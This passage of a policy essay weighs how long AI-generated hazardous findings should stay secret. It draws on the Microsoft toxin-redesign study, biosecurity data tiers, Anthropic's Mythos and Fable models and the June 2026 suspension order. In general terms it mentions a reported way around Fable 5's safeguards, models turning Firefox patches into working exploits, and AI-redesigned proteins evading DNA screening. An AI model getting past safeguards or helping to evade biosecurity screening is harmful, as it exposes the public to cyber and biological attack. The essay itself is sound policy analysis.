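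These estimates could be too low. According to *How far behind are open models*, the gap is almost twice what public tests show, so Epoch's general lag of four months would become nearly eight. Open models can also take longer than usual to match a sudden advance. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* puts Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected users in April 2026, about seven months ahead of the trend in computer security. If open models kept to the trend, they would need about a year to match it. CAISI, the American government's counterpart to AISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

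A lag in capability also differs from the time it takes to rediscover a particular fact. An open model may be able to find a certain flaw when nobody has asked it to look in the right place, and another company with a closed model may find the same flaw the next day. AISI warns against applying its results to other fields, and none of these estimates covers biology.

Even a one-year lag is short compared with the four years the Soviet Union took to test a bomb after Hiroshima. In computer security, secrecy can therefore mainly give defenders time to repair their systems, and it has little value after that.

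### The redesigned toxins

The best-documented attempt to keep an AI-related biological finding secret began at Microsoft in late 2023. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* recounts that researchers preparing a case study for a workshop found that AI tools could redesign proteins such as the toxin ricin so that DNA suppliers' screening software missed them. The researchers worked confidentially for ten months with suppliers, biosecurity organisations and other partners to develop fixes. They made the finding public only after the fixes were widely in use, a practice borrowed from computer security.

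The researchers then had to decide how much to publish. Some of the officials and experts they consulted wanted full transparency so that others could build on the work, and some urged restraint. According to The Tech (2025), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Science* rejected the first version because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. Eric Horvitz, who led the project, was not surprised, because he did not want hostile readers to be able to reproduce it.

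*Science* published the paper in October 2025, and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, holds the sensitive data and code. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by hazard. Researchers who want access must state their identity, employer and purpose, and an expert committee decides whether to grant it. Those approved then sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality.

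The arrangement provides for declassification "when risks subside" and for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS cannot continue. That goes further than Congress did in 1946, when it did not specify when nuclear secrets should be reconsidered. But Microsoft's account gives no date or test for deciding when the risks have subsided. At a National Academies workshop, James Diggans, who co-wrote the paper, called for more formal norms on what counts as a significant information hazard. Without such norms, the committee has little basis for judging declassification requests.

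The risk may also grow. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) found that the updated software still worked well against redesigned proteins, but they expect it to become less effective as design tools improve. They placed their own data under IBBIS's control. Microsoft has permanently endowed the programme, which protects researchers' access from budget cuts but also removes one of the usual pressures to close a collection that nobody needs any more.

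### Graded access to biological data

Bloomfield and colleagues want to control some biological data before anyone trains a model on them. They propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, numbered 0 to 4. Nearly all biological data would be at level 0, with no restrictions. The highest levels would cover data that could teach a model to predict or design more dangerous viruses. Scientists could work with the most sensitive data inside secure computing facilities, which would release only results that had passed a check.

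Like the 1948 guide to nuclear physics, the plan leaves the subject open apart from listed exceptions. It would apply only to new data, since nobody can withdraw what is already public. It also assumes that models can't learn the same things from ordinary genetic sequences as from the specialised measurements. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that this assumption needs more testing. If it is wrong, restricting the measurements will achieve less.

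Several provisions deal with faults in earlier systems of secrecy. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write rules precise enough for scientists to apply without guessing, and revise them regularly. Researchers would be guaranteed a decision by a deadline and could appeal to a neutral body. The rules would bind private laboratories as well as those with government grants. If a pathogen caused a significant outbreak, restrictions on data about it would end, because doctors and vaccine developers would need the data at once.

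Other proposals concern the AI tools. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, would control who can use them. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know your scientist*, would have research institutions vouch for their own staff, an idea they take from banks' checks against money laundering. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) explains that outside checks matter so much here because a chatbot can refuse a suspicious request, but a biological model cannot detect what its user intends and cannot refuse.

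In *Protein design meets biosecurity*, the protein designer David Baker and the geneticist George Church (2024) say that funders, publishers and policymakers should discourage scientists from using biosecurity "as an excuse to not share new methods and advances". They would instead have suppliers screen and record every DNA sequence they make. This resembles the nuclear controls on materials, which were usually more effective than secrecy. If screening missed a hazard that nobody had recognised when the order arrived, investigators could search the records for it later. The records would not cover suppliers that refused to take part.

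### Project Glasswing and the order of June 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted an entire model because it could find flaws in software. Biswas, in *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*, reports that the company did not intend to make the model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. Instead, selected organisations could use it to find and repair such flaws under a programme called Project Glasswing. Blaze News' *Too hot to handle* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the partners, and says that Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model.

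About two months later Anthropic made much of this capability public by launching Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards that block certain requests. It released Mythos 5, a version with some safeguards removed, to a limited group. According to Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals*, the group included security defenders, infrastructure providers and biology researchers. The American government and AISI had helped test the safeguards, but Anthropic decided when they were good enough.

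Within days, on 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's employees. Anthropic turned the models off for all customers to be sure of complying. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier AI model.

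According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said the demonstration it saw had found only a few minor flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. It also argued that the same standard would stop almost every new release by any leading developer. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, and officials had some reason for alarm. The day before, Senator Mark Warner had told a Senate committee that a Mythos model had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. He attributed this account to the head of the National Security Agency, but an anonymous official told the Associated Press only that the model had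 identified weaknesses during a test.

Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, reported on 1 July that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls, again without an explanation. The restriction had lasted less than three weeks, far less time than most nuclear secrets. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials ended it because Anthropic had fixed something, because they had overestimated the danger, or because customers had pressured them. Other developers can therefore learn little from the episode about how to avoid a similar order.

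### A born-secret rule for AI output

A general born-secret rule would make certain findings in biology, computer security and nuclear weapons secret as soon as an AI system produced them. Zhang and Henderson think the Atomic Energy Act may already have this effect for nuclear information, but they question whether such restrictions are the right tool and do not propose extending them to other fields. Bloomfield and colleagues come closer to proposing such a rule for pathogen data, since they would require scientists to classify their data before collecting them. They would still leave nearly everything open by default.

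The best argument for the rule is that a model can produce a dangerous finding and give it to a user before any official can classify it. Mistakes are hard to correct, because nobody can recall a published model or a design that people have copied. The rule would also cover private companies, which train the leading models.

Defining what the rule covered would be very hard. Restricted Data is at least tied to physical things, weapons and a few special materials, yet legislators in 1946 still failed to separate basic nuclear science from its dangerous applications. "All data" on how viruses infect people would include much of medicine, and "all data" on software flaws would include the daily work of every company that maintains a large program.

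The rule would also hinder repairs. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* describes how Mozilla repaired the flaws in its Firefox web browser that Mythos Preview had found. Under a strict born-secret rule, Mozilla's engineers would have needed government permission to read reports about their own browser. Many flaws affect software maintained by volunteers in several countries, and some of those volunteers could never get an American clearance. Meanwhile, a foreign open-weight model might find the same flaws within months.

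These objections are decisive for computer security but weaker for a small number of biological designs that few people need to see and nobody can quickly defend against. Even for those designs, a short automatic hold would provide most of the benefit. A company whose model produced a listed type of finding would have to keep it private and report it, much as the AEC asked researchers to report new enrichment methods. The hold would end after perhaps 30 days unless an independent board extended it. Officials would have time to examine the finding, but they could not keep it secret for decades by failing to act.

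### The power of those who hold the secrets

People who control hazardous knowledge can use it for their own advantage. AEC officials used secrecy to avoid lawsuits over radiation experiments, and the United States used its centrifuge data to control what Britain could sell. Bloomfield and colleagues report similar complaints about the federal committees that grant access to human genetic data. Some scientists thought the decisions were arbitrary or meant to block disfavoured research, and they had little opportunity to appeal.

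With AI, a private company may hold the secrets. Anthropic chose most of its named Glasswing partners from among the largest American technology and security firms, which could repair their products before smaller competitors knew what to look for. A company with a list of unrepaired flaws in other people's software could do great damage if it misused the list or if the list were stolen. A government with the same list might prefer to keep some flaws open for spying. In biology, *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* warns that poorer countries could fall further behind if they cannot afford to meet strict requirements.

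Open publication would also give criminals an advantage, since they can use a flaw immediately while a hospital may need weeks to install a repair. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* therefore lists early access for defenders among its proposed priorities. Such a head start is easier to justify if it is short and its recipients must make repairs that protect everyone, and harder to justify if the company that profits from the secret also decides how long to keep it. An independent board could at least publish how many secrets each holder has and how old they are, without describing any of them.

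The nuclear record shows that independent oversight is limited when governments can keep their weapons work secret. After the toxin study, the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy warned that attention to software flaws could distract from secret government weapons programmes. A government with such a programme would have its own scientists and could use public rules on secrecy to hide their work.

### Four ways to end a restriction

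| How the restriction ends | Example | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a fixed date | Automatic declassification of ordinary American secrets | Nobody has to act | The danger may remain on that date |
| After periodic review | The proposed Pathogen Data Board's regular revisions | Decisions can follow new evidence | Reviewers can renew it indefinitely |
| Once a defence exists | Microsoft's delay until DNA suppliers had fixes | Secrecy lasts as long as it has a purpose | A defence may be incomplete or never arrive |
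| Only by decision | Restricted Data, the order of June 2026 | Officials can respond to circumstances | Inaction keeps the secret |

A sunset clause ends secrecy on a fixed date unless an official renews it. The clause alone would not remove the reasoning that Wellerstein found behind lasting secrecy, because the official can decide each time that waiting a little longer is safer. But the official has to make that decision and can be asked to explain it, whereas Restricted Data stays secret by default.

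Developers have so far tended to prefer releasing material case by case rather than on a schedule. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in *AI-Nuclear Workstream* that it will publish material from its work on AI and nuclear threats only after careful expert review. The page gives no date for reconsidering what the Forum withholds. That caution is reasonable for a new group handling weapon risks, but the AEC's first reviewers could have justified theirs in the same way.

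How long to keep a hazardous finding secret depends mainly on how long defenders need to prepare and how soon somebody else will make the same discovery. If defenders can finish first, secrecy should last until they do. If a rival is likely to make the discovery before then, defenders need an early warning, even if it reveals something to attackers. If no defence is in sight, there is no obvious date to end the secrecy.

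### A software flaw that can be patched

In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Anthropic reported them to Mozilla, which rated 14 highly severe and sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users. By June, the open-weight GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow tasks. Mozilla therefore had roughly four months before anyone could download a model of similar skill, although the tests do not show that GLM-5.2 would have found the same flaws.

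Suppose a new closed model finds another serious flaw on 1 January. The developers write a fix by 15 January and release it on 1 February, and nearly all users have it by 1 April. If open-weight models follow four to seven months behind, an open-weight model of comparable skill appears between May and August. The developers can publish the details in April, before most attackers could have found the flaw on their own. Other programmers can then check whether their own software has a similar flaw.

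This schedule is weakest in the second half of January. Firefox's code is public, so an attacker can see a repair before users receive it and work out the flaw it fixes. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned such repairs into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Keeping the original bug report secret does not prevent this. Developers would do more good by shortening the time between publishing a repair and sending it to users.

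This also weakens the case for long secrecy afterwards. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, the company usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. It released some of the Mythos reports early because of intense interest and the urgency of similar work on other software. This somewhat increased the risk to users who had not updated, but an attacker could already have learned a good deal from the fix itself.

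The best rule for such a flaw is to publish it once most users have the repair, or after a fixed deadline if the developer does nothing. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives developers 90 days. Medical devices or industrial equipment that owners cannot easily update may need a longer deadline, but those owners should get an early private warning so that they can disconnect or replace the equipment.

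### A biological design with no countermeasure

Suppose instead that a company asks a biological model to look for weaknesses in a vaccine, and the model proposes a pathogen that the vaccine would not stop. No other vaccine or treatment exists. Nobody knows whether the design would work, and making it to find out would create the danger the company wants to prevent. The Nth Country team's reviewers had a similar difficulty with an untested bomb design, but they could compare it with designs the government had tested.

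A fixed expiry date would be reckless. If there were a 10 per cent chance each year that somebody else would find the design, there would be a 59 per cent chance that nobody had found it after five years. Publishing it then would more likely than not reveal something new. Waiting for a defence is a better principle, but a vaccine that works in a laboratory protects few people until manufacturers have produced it and health services have distributed it. In the toxin case, the researchers withheld the data even though the DNA suppliers already had their fixes.

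Periodic review by a board independent of the company, perhaps every two years, suits this case best. The board could separate the warning from the design. Vaccine developers need to know that the vaccine has a weakness, and DNA suppliers need enough information to recognise a suspicious order, but neither group necessarily needs the full design. The general warning could be made public early, as long as it did not point readers towards the design.

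If the board missed a review, custody of the design could pass to another organisation, which would have to justify keeping it. The design should not become public automatically, because that could publish a weapon by accident. A transfer would still give inaction a consequence, which is the main benefit of a sunset clause. IBBIS's plan for a successor shows that such a transfer is practical, although that plan applies only if IBBIS can no longer do the work.

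The board might also decide to destroy the design once vaccine developers and DNA suppliers had what they needed. The American government could not do that with its bomb designs because it wanted to keep making bombs, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention forbids countries to make biological weapons. Destroying the file would remove the risk of a leak, but it would make later screening software harder to test. It would also not be enough by itself, because the model could generate the same design for the next person who asked about the vaccine.
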